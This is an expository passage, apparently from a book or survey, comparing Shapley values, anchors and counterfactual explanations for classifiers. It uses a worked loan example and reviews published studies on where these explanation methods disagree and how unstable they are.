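B's payment history has a Shapley value of +5/24 although it is irrelevant to the refusal. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva consider such cases a fundamental flaw in the use of Shapley values to explain classifiers. They first argued this in February 2023 in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, which also gives cases where an irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one, and cases where a relevant feature has a value of zero.

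*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a classifier with four binary features that outputs 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0, and changing any one of the last three would flip it. The first feature is irrelevant here, because the output is 0 whatever its value as long as the others are all 0. Yet its Shapley value is 0.172, while each of the other three has −0.120, so ranking the features by the magnitude of their Shapley values would put the irrelevant one first.

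The reason is the same as for B's history. The first feature is 0 in every input with an output of 1, so learning that it is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. This information stops mattering only when we already know the other three features, and the Shapley value averages over every stage at which we could learn it.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. The table shows the percentage of functions that had each problem for at least one input.

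| Problem | Functions affected |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value of all | 1.90% |

The 61.72% overstates the problem for a person with one decision to explain, because a function is counted if even one of its 16 inputs is bad. By the paper's totals, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for about 10% of all inputs, and had the largest Shapley value for about 0.16%. Most of these functions are arbitrary patterns of zeros and ones, unlike the rules that banks use. In the loan classifier, six of the eight applicants have an irrelevant feature with a non-zero value, but no irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

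Larger classifiers can be affected too. Huang and Marques-Silva proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, the published version of their argument, gives a more striking example. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The prediction is always 1 for honours students. For other students, it is 4 if they study arts and come from a rural home, 7 if they study arts and come from an urban home, and 0 if they study anything else. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban home, only honours status matters to the prediction of 1, but its Shapley value is 0. The field of study gets −0.5 and the urban home 0.08. If we change the 4 and the 7 to 2 and 3, honours status gets the largest value,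 even though the prediction for honours students is still 1.

The zero in this example comes from contributions that cancel out. Honours status lowers the expected number when we learn it first, because the average over all students is about 1.4. It raises the number when we already know the student is in the sciences, because other science students get a prediction of 0.

The example also depends on treating the output as a quantity. If we only want to explain why the prediction is 1 instead of something else, we can score a prediction of 1 as 1 and every other prediction as 0. Honours status then gets the whole gap of 0.5, and the other two features get zero. But this rescoring doesn't help in B's case or in the four-feature example, where the outputs are already 0 and 1.

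### Is it a flaw or a different question?

One reply is that Shapley values don't measure relevance. They compare B with the average applicant, and B's good history makes B more likely than average to get a loan. If we knew only B's history, the chance of approval would be 3/4 instead of 3/8. Relevance concerns what can preserve or change the decision once B's income and savings are fixed.

The dispute is partly about the word "influence". Marques-Silva and Huang quote an early promise by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. The null player axiom doesn't guarantee a zero for B's history, because that feature makes a difference to several coalitions. Marques-Silva and Huang read "no influence" as irrelevance to the particular decision, and Shapley values don't meet the stronger requirement that every feature irrelevant in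 this sense gets zero.

I think the reply successfully defends the mathematics, but not how people often use the numbers. Someone who sees features ranked by importance is likely to assume that the top feature mattered to the decision. The example with four features shows that this assumption can be false even when the Shapley values are exact.

Relevance also has limits as a measure of importance. A feature is either relevant or not, so A's three features are equally relevant even though history alone is enough for a refusal. A single odd combination of values can also make a feature relevant, even if no real applicant has that combination.

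### Corrected scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, keep Shapley's formula but replace the usual value function, the classifier's average output, which they blame for the misleading results. Their value function assigns a coalition 1 if it is a sufficient set and 0 if it isn't. In each order, the feature that makes the known features sufficient gets the credit.

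For A, history gets the credit in the four of six orders where we don't learn both income and savings before it. Its corrected score is therefore 2/3, while income and savings get 1/6 each. For B, we need both income and savings, so whichever we learn later gets the credit. Each gets 1/2, and history gets 0.

A feature's corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also don't depend on which numbers stand for the classes, so the college could no longer change the ranking by changing the predictions for other students. But every score is positive or zero, so B no longer learns that a good history is an advantage. The scores also don't add up to the gap between a prediction and the average.

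Other methods also turn sufficient sets into scores. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) rules out the Shapley value for this purpose because that value depends on more than the minimal sufficient sets, and considers three alternative indices. One of them, the Holler-Packel index, counts how many minimal sufficient sets contain a feature. Each of A's three features appears in one such set, so they would all get the same score. The Deegan-Packel index also divides each set's credit by its size, which gives A's history twice as much as income or savings, so the choice of index can change how important a feature appears even when the sufficient sets are the same.

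For complex classifiers, Létoffé and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, checks sufficiency only within a sample of inputs. If no other applicant in the sample has exactly A's income, nuSHAP treats income as sufficient on its own, because the sample has no applicant with the same income and a different decision. Grouping incomes into ranges would reduce this problem but would make the scores depend on which ranges are chosen.

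In tests on 11 datasets, nuSHAP and SHAP often ranked features differently. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two, but that is too strong for some of the datasets. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features, the average was 0.84 for iris flowers and 0 for images of handwritten digits. In 2020, Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues reported a strong correlation between change sets and SHAP's explanations.

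### Weights and what would change the decision

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) had already criticised feature attributions from the perspective of counterfactual explanations. They acknowledged that attribution methods "were not designed to explain system decisions", but were concerned that people use them for that purpose anyway.

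The explanations can differ partly because a score is different from a decision. In one example, an input has three features, X, Y and Z, which are all 1, and the reference value for each is 0. The score is X + Y + 10XZ + 10YZ, and the decision is positive if the score is at least 1. The Shapley values for the score are 6 for X, 6 for Y and 10 for Z. But Z can't affect the decision. If X or Y is 1, the score reaches the threshold without Z, and if both are 0, the score is 0 whatever Z is.

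We can avoid this by computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the score. Z then gets 0, and X and Y get 1/2 each. However, Fernández-Loría and colleagues found two other rules with the same values.

| The decision is positive if | X | Y | Z | What flips the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | changing both X and Y |
| X and Y are both 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | changing either X or Y |
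| only X is 1, only Y is 1, or all three are 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | changing any one of the three |

Someone given these values can't tell whether they need to change one feature or two. With the last rule, they would also wrongly conclude that Z doesn't matter. Z's contributions are positive in some orders and negative in others, so they cancel out.

The corrected scores don't distinguish the first two rules either. In any order of the features, the feature that completes a sufficient set also completes a change set when we go through the order backwards, because a set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it are not a change set. Every order has a reverse, so we get the same scores whether we give credit for completing sufficient sets or change sets. B's corrected scores are 0, 1/2 and 1/2 both in the original population, where B needs one change, and among the real applicants of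 the linked population, where B needs two.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same ambiguity with real data. They took 71,938 LendingClub loans with the same interest rate and duration, trained a logistic regression on 70% of them, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. They computed Shapley values for the decision on each of four refused loans. For two, Loan 1 and Loan 4, they also listed every minimal set of features that would reverse the decision if set to their average values.

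SHAP ranked the size of the loan first in all four cases. Loan 1 had six counterfactual explanations and Loan 4 had fifteen, but the only one they shared was that the loan was too large. When the researchers allowed only the loan amount and income to change for Loan 4, each got a SHAP weight of 0.5, and changing either was enough to reverse the decision. They then lowered the risk threshold by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant now had to change both, but each weight was still 0.5.

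These results show that a list of weights leaves out how the features combine. But counterfactual explanations, like Shapley values, depend on the choice of replacement values. Loan 1 was $16,122 larger than the average loan, so reducing it to the average was one way to reverse the refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then replaced each feature with the value they would expect for an approved applicant who was otherwise similar. By that standard the loan was only $123 too large, and the only remaining explanation was that the applicant's income was $32,568 too low. Fifteen explanations are also a lot for one applicant to read, so somebody still has to choose among them.

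### Attempts at a common account

For the loan classifier, Shapley values and anchors are computed from the same approval rates. A coalition's value is the share of matching applicants the bank approves. For a refused applicant, the precision of the corresponding rule is the share the bank refuses, so the two add up to 1. For example, the bank approves three quarters of applicants with a good history, so for B the coalition {history} has a value of 3/4 and the rule "history good" has a precision of 1/4.

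Shapley values average the differences between these shares, while Anchors looks for a widely applicable rule with a precision close to 1. The shares also identify the change sets, because if the bank approves at least one applicant who matches B on certain features, B can get a loan by changing only the others. So the explanations differ largely because the methods summarise the same table in different ways.

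Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) developed this connection into a general framework in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. They define a condition's sufficiency as how often the decision occurs when the condition holds, and its necessity as how often the condition holds when the decision occurs. "History not good" is fully sufficient for a refusal, and four of the five refused applicants satisfy it, so its necessity is 4/5. "Income not high and savings not high" is also fully sufficient, but its necessity is only 2/5. Their algorithm, LENS, searches for minimal conditions whose sufficiency passes a chosen threshold. It can return several, so A could learn about both reasons for the refusal.

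Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, define the two terms by what would happen if a feature changed. Their *sufficiency score* is the probability that a refused applicant would have got the loan with a better value of the feature. Their *necessity score* is the probability that an approved applicant would have been refused with a worse value. In their example, Maeve, a refused applicant, would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. Irrfan, who got a loan, would have had a 53% chance of refusal with a worse credit history.

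In the loan classifier, an approved applicant who lost a good history would always be refused, so a good history has a necessity score of 1. If the four applicants without a good history were given one, the bank would approve three of them, so its sufficiency score is 3/4. A is the applicant who would still be refused, so the sufficiency score given A's income and savings is 0, even though {history} is a sufficient set for A's refusal. These results are compatible because the score measures whether a good history is enough to get a loan, while the sufficient set shows that A's lack of one is enough to be refused.

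Income and savings also have sufficiency scores of 0 for A, because no single change is enough. The scores for separate features therefore don't show that A could get a loan by changing two. Galhotra and colleagues' system, LEWIS, searches separately for the smallest set of changes likely to succeed. It also uses a diagram of which attributes affect which others, so that a change in one can carry over to those it affects. If the diagram is right, this brings the results closer to what would happen to a real applicant.

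*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) proposes another approach, Counterfactual SHAP, which computes Shapley values with counterfactuals as the background data. It compares B with people who got the loan and differ from B as little as possible, instead of with the average applicant. One of B's two nearest counterfactuals differs from B only in income, so income gets the whole gap of −1. The other differs only in savings, so savings gets the whole gap. The table shows the averages over each applicant's two nearest counterfactuals.

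| Values for history, income and savings | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | −5/24, −2/24, −2/24 | +5/24, −7/24, −7/24 |
| Corrected scores | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley values with counterfactual background | −1/2, −1/4, −1/4 | 0, −1/2, −1/2 |

B's history now gets zero because it is the same in B's file and in both counterfactuals. Every irrelevant feature gets zero if each background case differs from the file being explained by only a minimal set of changes. Huang and Marques-Silva's criticism is therefore much weaker against this version, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist. But the values still don't show that B needs one change and A needs two, and they depend on which counterfactuals the search found. If it had found only "high income" for B, savings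 would also get zero.

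## How often do explanation methods disagree on real models?

We can check by hand that the three explanations of a refusal are all correct for the eight loan applicants, even when they seem to conflict. With real models, researchers have to measure agreement over hundreds or thousands of decisions. They first need to put the explanations in a common format, because there is no obvious way to measure how similar a list of numbers, a rule and an altered input are.

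### Reducing explanations to lists of features

To compare the methods, researchers usually reduce each explanation to a set of features. The set contains the k features with the largest absolute attributions for a feature attribution, the features in the rule for an anchor, and the features that change for a counterfactual.

All of these conversions lose information. A top-k list leaves out the size and direction of each contribution, and the choice of k can be arbitrary. Applicant A's income and savings have the same Shapley value, for example, so A has no clear top two. A list of an anchor's features leaves out the rule's precision and coverage, and "income" could stand for an income below £20,000 or below £60,000. A list of changed features doesn't show whether the applicant needs to earn another £100 or another £50,000.

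If a search returns several counterfactuals, we can also score each feature by how often it changes. A's two nearest counterfactuals both change history, and income and savings change in one each, so history scores 1 and the other two score 1/2. B's scores are 0 for history and 1/2 each for income and savings. The scores add up to the average number of changes, which is two for A and one for B. Shapley values don't show this difference.

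Feature attributions share a format, so they are easier to compare. Suppose two methods explain the same refusal as follows, with each feature's rank in brackets.

| Feature | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.40 (1) | −0.20 (3) |
| Debt | −0.30 (2) | +0.25 (2) |
| Savings | −0.20 (3) | −0.10 (4) |
| Age | +0.10 (4) | −0.35 (1) |
| Years in job | −0.05 (5) | −0.05 (5) |

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines six measures of agreement. The table below shows their values for this example, using the top three features for the first four measures and all five for the other two.

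| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | top features in common (income, debt) | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | those that also have the same sign (income) | 1/3 |
| Rank agreement | those that also have the same rank (debt) | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | those with the same sign and rank | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 6/10 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the whole rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.3 |

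To calculate the rank correlation, we square the difference between each feature's two ranks and add the squares, which gives 4 + 0 + 1 + 9 + 0 = 14. For five features, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 14/120 = 0.3.

A feature agreement of 2/3 is hardly better than chance, because two sets of three features picked at random from five would have an average agreement of 0.6.

### Disagreement among attribution methods

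Krishna and colleagues based their measures on interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees mostly took disagreement to mean different top features, opposite signs or a different order. All but one thought the numbers themselves were not comparable across methods.

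The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. The other four use the model's gradients, so they don't treat it as a black box. All six produce attributions, so the study, published in a journal in 2024, doesn't show how often Shapley values disagree with anchors or counterfactual explanations.

Two of the datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS. They disagreed at least as much on the neural networks as on logistic regression.

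For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. Results for photographs depended on whether the features were regions or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of a photograph, while two of the gradient methods had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored individual pixels.

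The measures account for some of these differences. On COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. For text, they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average article, so two random lists would have a feature agreement of about 0.25. A lower figure for text therefore doesn't by itself show that the methods do worse there.

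Random error probably explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers increased the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much. Random error can matter more with less computation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found substantial disagreement between repeated runs of SHAP on the same prediction.

Krishna and colleagues also studied how people settle conflicts between explanations. They showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, choosing for each pair of methods the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike. Even so, in 68% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

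When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option, compared with 7% for the least popular method. They commonly said they chose a method because it had a better theory or a more recent paper, because its explanation matched their intuition, or because LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Relying on intuition is risky because people often use explanations to find out whether a model has learned something unexpected.

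Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two suggested measuring which explanation matched the model better. The paper's headline figure, that 86% lacked a principled approach, therefore represents 12 of 14 people.

Counterfactual methods disagree with one another too. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) examined 92,000 explanations and found "alarmingly high disagreement levels". It warns that someone choosing among several explanations can include or leave out particular features at will. But counterfactuals that disagree can all be correct, as B's two are.

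### Testing top features with counterfactuals

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* compared attributions with counterfactuals directly. The researchers, who included DiCE's three developers, took 200 test inputs from each of the Adult, LendingClub and German Credit datasets and found each input's top three features according to LIME and SHAP. They then tested each of these features by running one counterfactual search that could change only that feature and another that could change everything except that feature.

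They call a feature *necessary* to the extent that the first search succeeds and *sufficient* to the extent that the second one fails. The first search therefore tests whether the feature alone is a change set, and the second tests whether it alone is a sufficient set. A's top feature, payment history, is sufficient but not necessary. B's income and savings are each necessary but not sufficient.

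On the real data, top features often failed both tests. For German Credit, changing only one top feature produced less than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often less than 30%, while changing the features outside the top three produced nearly all of the requested counterfactuals. For both Adult and German Credit, the search almost always found counterfactuals with a top feature held fixed, so the sufficiency scores were close to zero.

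These tests are demanding. For German Credit, the first test compares one feature with 17 others that can all change together. The researchers also requested up to eight different counterfactuals per input, and many features have fewer than eight values. In the LendingClub data, changing LIME's top feature nearly always produced a counterfactual when the researchers requested only one. But the dominant feature was the loan's grade, which has seven levels and so can change to only six others. A request for eight counterfactuals that change only the grade can't fully succeed.

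Higher-ranked features were generally more likely to change the decision by themselves, so the rankings contained some useful information. However, a refused applicant couldn't assume that improving the top feature alone would reverse the refusal.

The researchers also scored each feature by how often it changed in a set of counterfactuals. For German Credit, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those from LIME and SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average were DiCE's top two for 98% of the inputs. DiCE's search rewards diversity, so it tends to change features that a search for the nearest counterfactual might not. Scores from Wachter and colleagues' method, which has no such reward, agreed moderately well with those from LIME and SHAP.

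Disagreement was greatest for a neural network that predicted hospital admissions from 222 features. LIME and SHAP agreed well on average for the smaller datasets, but their scores for this network were almost uncorrelated. LIME gave the most importance to patients' complaints, SHAP to demographic features such as race and gender, and DiCE to measures of how ill the patient was on arrival. Someone who used only LIME to check the model for fairness could easily conclude that demographic features hardly mattered.

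### Anchors and SHAP compared with exact explanations

When two methods disagree, we usually don't know which is closer to the truth. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, 2020) avoided this problem by studying naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. Minimal sufficient sets are easy to find for these classifiers.

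In one of their examples, a model predicts whether a listener is young from whether they like each of four radio stations. For one listener, the score is 2.56 above the threshold. Changing the answers for the four stations lowers the score by at most 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49 respectively. Changing the last two together lowers it by at most 2.49, which isn't enough to change the decision, so the answers for the first two stations are a sufficient set.

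The researchers applied the method to 37 datasets and found an average of about 29,000 minimal sufficient sets per decision, even though they stopped counting at a million. An anchor shows at most one of these sets, so two correct rules for the same decision can look completely different.

For the Adult data and a set of emails, Marques-Silva and colleagues counted how often each feature appeared in the minimal sufficient sets. They compared each anchor's features with an equally long list of the features that appeared most often, and SHAP's top five features with the five that appeared most often. Both methods usually matched these lists well, but more than 2,000 anchors shared no features with their lists, and the researchers consider those anchors less trustworthy.

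However, an anchor can be correct and still fail this test. Suppose a bank gives 5 points for a poor payment history, 4 for a low income, and 1 each for low savings and high debt, and refuses anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant with all four problems has three minimal sufficient sets: {history}, {income, savings} and {income, debt}. The anchor "history not good" guarantees a refusal, but income appears in the most sets, so the anchor would have no overlap with the reference list.

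Anchors took 1.55 seconds per explanation on average and SHAP took 99.58 seconds, while the exact method took at most tens of microseconds. The exact method is fast because it reads the contributions from inside the classifier, but it works only for naive Bayes and other linear classifiers.

### Rules and attributions side by side

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays rules and attributions for the same random forest on one screen. Rather than using anchors, the tool extracts rules from the paths through the forest's trees and counts how many include each range of a feature's values. It also shows the average attributions from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME for the same ranges.

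For German Credit, the rules and all three attribution methods linked savings below 100 Deutschmarks to a bad credit risk, and they broadly agreed about long loans and large loans. The attribution methods also agreed about the feature "other installment plans", but the rules showed the opposite effect. Even the two SHAP methods differed about age. TreeSHAP found effects for both younger and older applicants, while KernelSHAP found a clear effect only for the youngest.

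The conflict over installment plans may come from how the tool counts rules. It counts a rule once whether the rule affects half of the applicants or almost none, whereas an average attribution depends on how much the prediction changes. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues judged agreement by eye, so their study doesn't provide a rate of disagreement. Three experts who tried the tool on weather data all thought it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed that they understood why the model made its prediction, and the other two were unsure.

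### Two causes of disagreement

Herbinger and colleagues, who developed GRANITE, trace disagreement between attribution methods to dependence and interaction between features. Dependence makes marginal and conditional replacement give different results. Interaction means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

Interactions between features matter because some methods reveal a feature only before all the others or only after them, while the Shapley value averages over all orders.

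A simplified version of Herbinger and colleagues' example shows how dividing the data can help. Suppose a model's output is 3 × X₁ × X₂, where the two features are independent, X₁ averages 0, and X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. For an input with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1, the output is 6. If we reveal X₁ first, its contribution is 0, because the positive and negative values of X₂ cancel out. If we reveal it last, its contribution is 6. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 3. If we consider only inputs with X₂ = 1, the output is 3 × X₁, and all three figures are 6.

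GRANITE searches for such divisions automatically. It tries many ways to split the data in two, picks the split that reduces disagreement most, and then splits the resulting regions in the same way. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. The table shows how much disagreement remained for one of them, a boosted-tree model.

| Source of disagreement | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
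|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Dependence between features | 36% | 16% | 11% |

Some of the regions are easy to understand, such as working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, and other days, when they peak in the afternoon. But three levels of splits can produce eight regions, and features with gradual effects may need many more. As in the loan example, part of the agreement comes from the change of baseline. The analysis covers only attribution methods that differ in how they replace features or handle interactions, so it can't reconcile an attribution with an anchor or a counterfactual.

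*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because the training was designed to produce it.

### Can a faithfulness score pick the right method?

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model behaves for the given input. We can't simply choose the method with the best faithfulness score, because there are many such scores, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* shows that they also conflict with one another.

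In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analysed eight of these scores and sorted them into three groups. Some test whether attribution values predict how the model's score changes when the input is altered. Others remove the features an explanation names and test whether the model's score falls. The rest keep those features, remove or alter the others, and test whether the model's score stays about the same.

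An example from their paper shows how the tests can conflict. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The lender can name only two reasons for refusing the applicant. We can test two possible notices by replacing features with those of an approved applicant.

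| Reasons named | Fall in log odds if we replace these two | Log odds that remain if we replace the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, credit applications | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit use, late payments | 7 | 3 |

The second notice is more faithful if we test the model without the named features, and the first is more faithful if we test it with only those features. Both tests measure the model's behaviour correctly.

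The same conflict would affect a comparison of the three families. Counterfactual explanations should do well on tests that alter the features they name, and anchors on tests that alter all the other features. The choice of score could therefore largely determine which method ranks first.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of method should depend on what the explanation is for. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. In the example, the short history and the credit use each get 2, half of their joint effect, so the lender would name late payments and credit applications instead. If the applicant's credit use was recorded incorrectly, the notice would give them no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the log odds by 4.

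Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one separately can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two features is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears important. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both cases.

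## How much does an explanation change when the decision stays the same?

Even a single explanation method can give different results for the same decision. A bank might explain a refusal, run the same software again the next day, and get different reasons. The software may have drawn a different random sample, or an analyst may have changed a setting. The applicant's file may have changed slightly, or the bank may have switched to another model that makes the same decision. Changes due to random sampling provide no information about the classifier, but those due to a new input or model may be correct.

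### The analyst's settings

SHAP fills in unknown features with values from background data, so someone has to choose that data. With the marginal method, the Shapley values computed against a group of background applicants are the average of the values computed against each one. The table shows Applicant A's values against each possible background applicant.

| Background | History | Income | Savings |
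|---|---|---|---|
| Good history, high income, high savings | −2/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Good history, high income | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Good history, high savings | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Any of the five refused applicants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight applicants | −5/24 | −2/24 | −2/24 |

All these values are correct, but they compare A with different people. The applicant with only a good history and a high income has low savings, as A does, so savings can't account for any of the difference between them. A's history matters four times as much as income when A is compared with the applicant who has all three features, and two and a half times as much when A is compared with the whole population.

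For Applicant B, the background even determines whether payment history appears in the explanation. Its Shapley value is +5/24 when the background is all eight applicants, but 0 when it is only the three approved ones, who all have a good payment history, as B does.

Anchors also depends on the population it uses to test its rules. B's anchor is "income not high and savings not high", because "income not high" alone has a precision of 3/4. Suppose the classifier and B's file stayed the same, but only 4% of people had high savings, independently of the other features. The bank would then approve 2% of people without a high income, so "income not high" would have a precision of 0.98 and would become B's anchor.

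The anchor changes when the share of people with high savings passes 10%, where the precision of "income not high" is exactly 0.95. A bank that tests rules on its wealthier customers could therefore give B a different explanation from a bank that tests them on the general public. Anchors can even draw its test inputs from a purely synthetic distribution, as Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) point out in *CFIRE*. Raising the precision threshold to 0.99 would also restore the second condition of B's anchor, even if only 4% of people had high savings.

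For counterfactual explanations, the main settings are the distance measure and the search procedure. B's two nearest counterfactuals, "high income" and "high savings", each require one change. If the bank shows only one of them, which one B sees depends on the arbitrary order in which the program tries the features. If an analyst counts a change in savings half as much as a change in income, "high savings" becomes the nearest counterfactual and B hears only about savings.

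### Random sampling

KernelSHAP usually samples both the background data and the coalitions, and small sampling errors in the values can reverse a ranking. Suppose we compute A's Shapley values with 100 background applicants drawn at random from the population. The values for income and savings will usually be between −0.05 and −0.12, fairly close to the exact value of −0.083 for both. But because the exact values are equal, which feature ranks second depends on the sample. Each ranks second in about 46% of samples, and they tie in about 8%.

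*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measured how often rankings change with real models. The study ran SHAP five times on each prediction, with a new sample of 100 background cases each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table shows how often two runs disagreed when KernelSHAP explained a neural network called FT-Transformer. Give Me Some Credit is a dataset for predicting which borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments.

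| Dataset | Features | Different top feature | Different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

For about two thirds of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature wasn't the same in all five runs. Yet the explanations looked stable when the researchers compared the sizes of the values instead of the rankings. Almost no two runs were as far apart as two randomly generated lists of values typically are. Someone who reads only the top few reasons could therefore see a lot of change that a distance-based test would miss.

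One applicant in German Credit had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the size of the loan ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and the number of existing loans from second to eleventh. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features were each in the top three in at least four runs.

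Explanations were generally more stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones, but the reverse was true for several models trained on Give Me Some Credit. This may be because only 6.7% of the borrowers in this dataset fell seriously behind. If a model gives a borrower a risk of 3%, the Shapley values of the ten features add up to the difference between that risk and the average, which is less than four percentage points. The individual values are therefore small, and their ranking changes easily.

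More background data made the top three features more consistent between runs, but did not always remove the differences. With 1,600 background cases instead of 100, the share of run pairs with a different top three fell from 49% to 19% for Give Me Some Credit. For Diabetes, the differences disappeared with all 313 training cases. For German Credit, about 9% to 13% of run pairs still differed with all 790 training cases. The background was then the same in every run, so the remaining variation presumably came from which coalitions the program used. Sixteen features form 65,536 coalitions, and the program used at most 1,024 of them.

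Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied the error from sampling coalitions. They estimated the Shapley values for one income prediction 250 times and compared the results with values from a much larger sample. Nearly all the error was random rather than systematic. Its variance was inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so halving the typical error takes four times as many.

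They also found a way to reduce this error that takes little computation. Whenever the program samples a coalition, it also evaluates the opposite one, such as {income, savings} after {history}. Each feature is then known in exactly half of the sampled coalitions. On four datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples as this version to reach the same accuracy.

Anchors can also return a different rule each time it runs, because it estimates precision from random samples. Lopardo and colleagues proved that their idealised version still finds the right anchor if that rule's precision is far enough above its competitors'. For a threshold of 0.95, the gap is large enough if the best rule has a precision of at least 0.9875, its competitors have at most 0.9625, and every estimate is within 0.0125 of the true value. The threshold also has to rise by the size of the largest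 error, so that a shorter rule can't pass because its precision was overestimated. Estimating a precision of 0.9625 that accurately takes about 900 samples.

Real rules are often closer together in precision than this. If exactly 10% of people had high savings, "income not high" would have a precision of exactly 0.95, and B's anchor would have one condition or two depending on chance. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) reports that Anchors produced seven different rules for identical copies of an input from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Several of these rules may have been correct, since a real decision can have thousands of minimal sufficient sets. But a defendant who received one of them wouldn't know that another run would have given a different reason.

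A counterfactual search that starts from a random point can also give different results on different runs, such as either of A's two nearest counterfactuals. This variation is less of a problem than it is for Shapley values in one respect, because each counterfactual is easy to check. However, the check doesn't show whether another run would have found an easier change.

### A slightly different input

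Applicants A and B differ only in their payment history, and the bank refuses both. Each of the three methods still gives the two applicants different explanations. A method that gave both the same explanation would be more stable but wrong about at least one of them.

When a small change in the input moves a classifier's score a lot, the Shapley values have to change a lot too, because they always add up to the gap between the score and the average score. If an extra thousand in savings raises an applicant's score from 0.10 to 0.40, the values have to rise by 0.30 in total, even though the bank still refuses the applicant. This change in the explanation is correct, although we might wonder whether the model should respond so strongly to an extra thousand.

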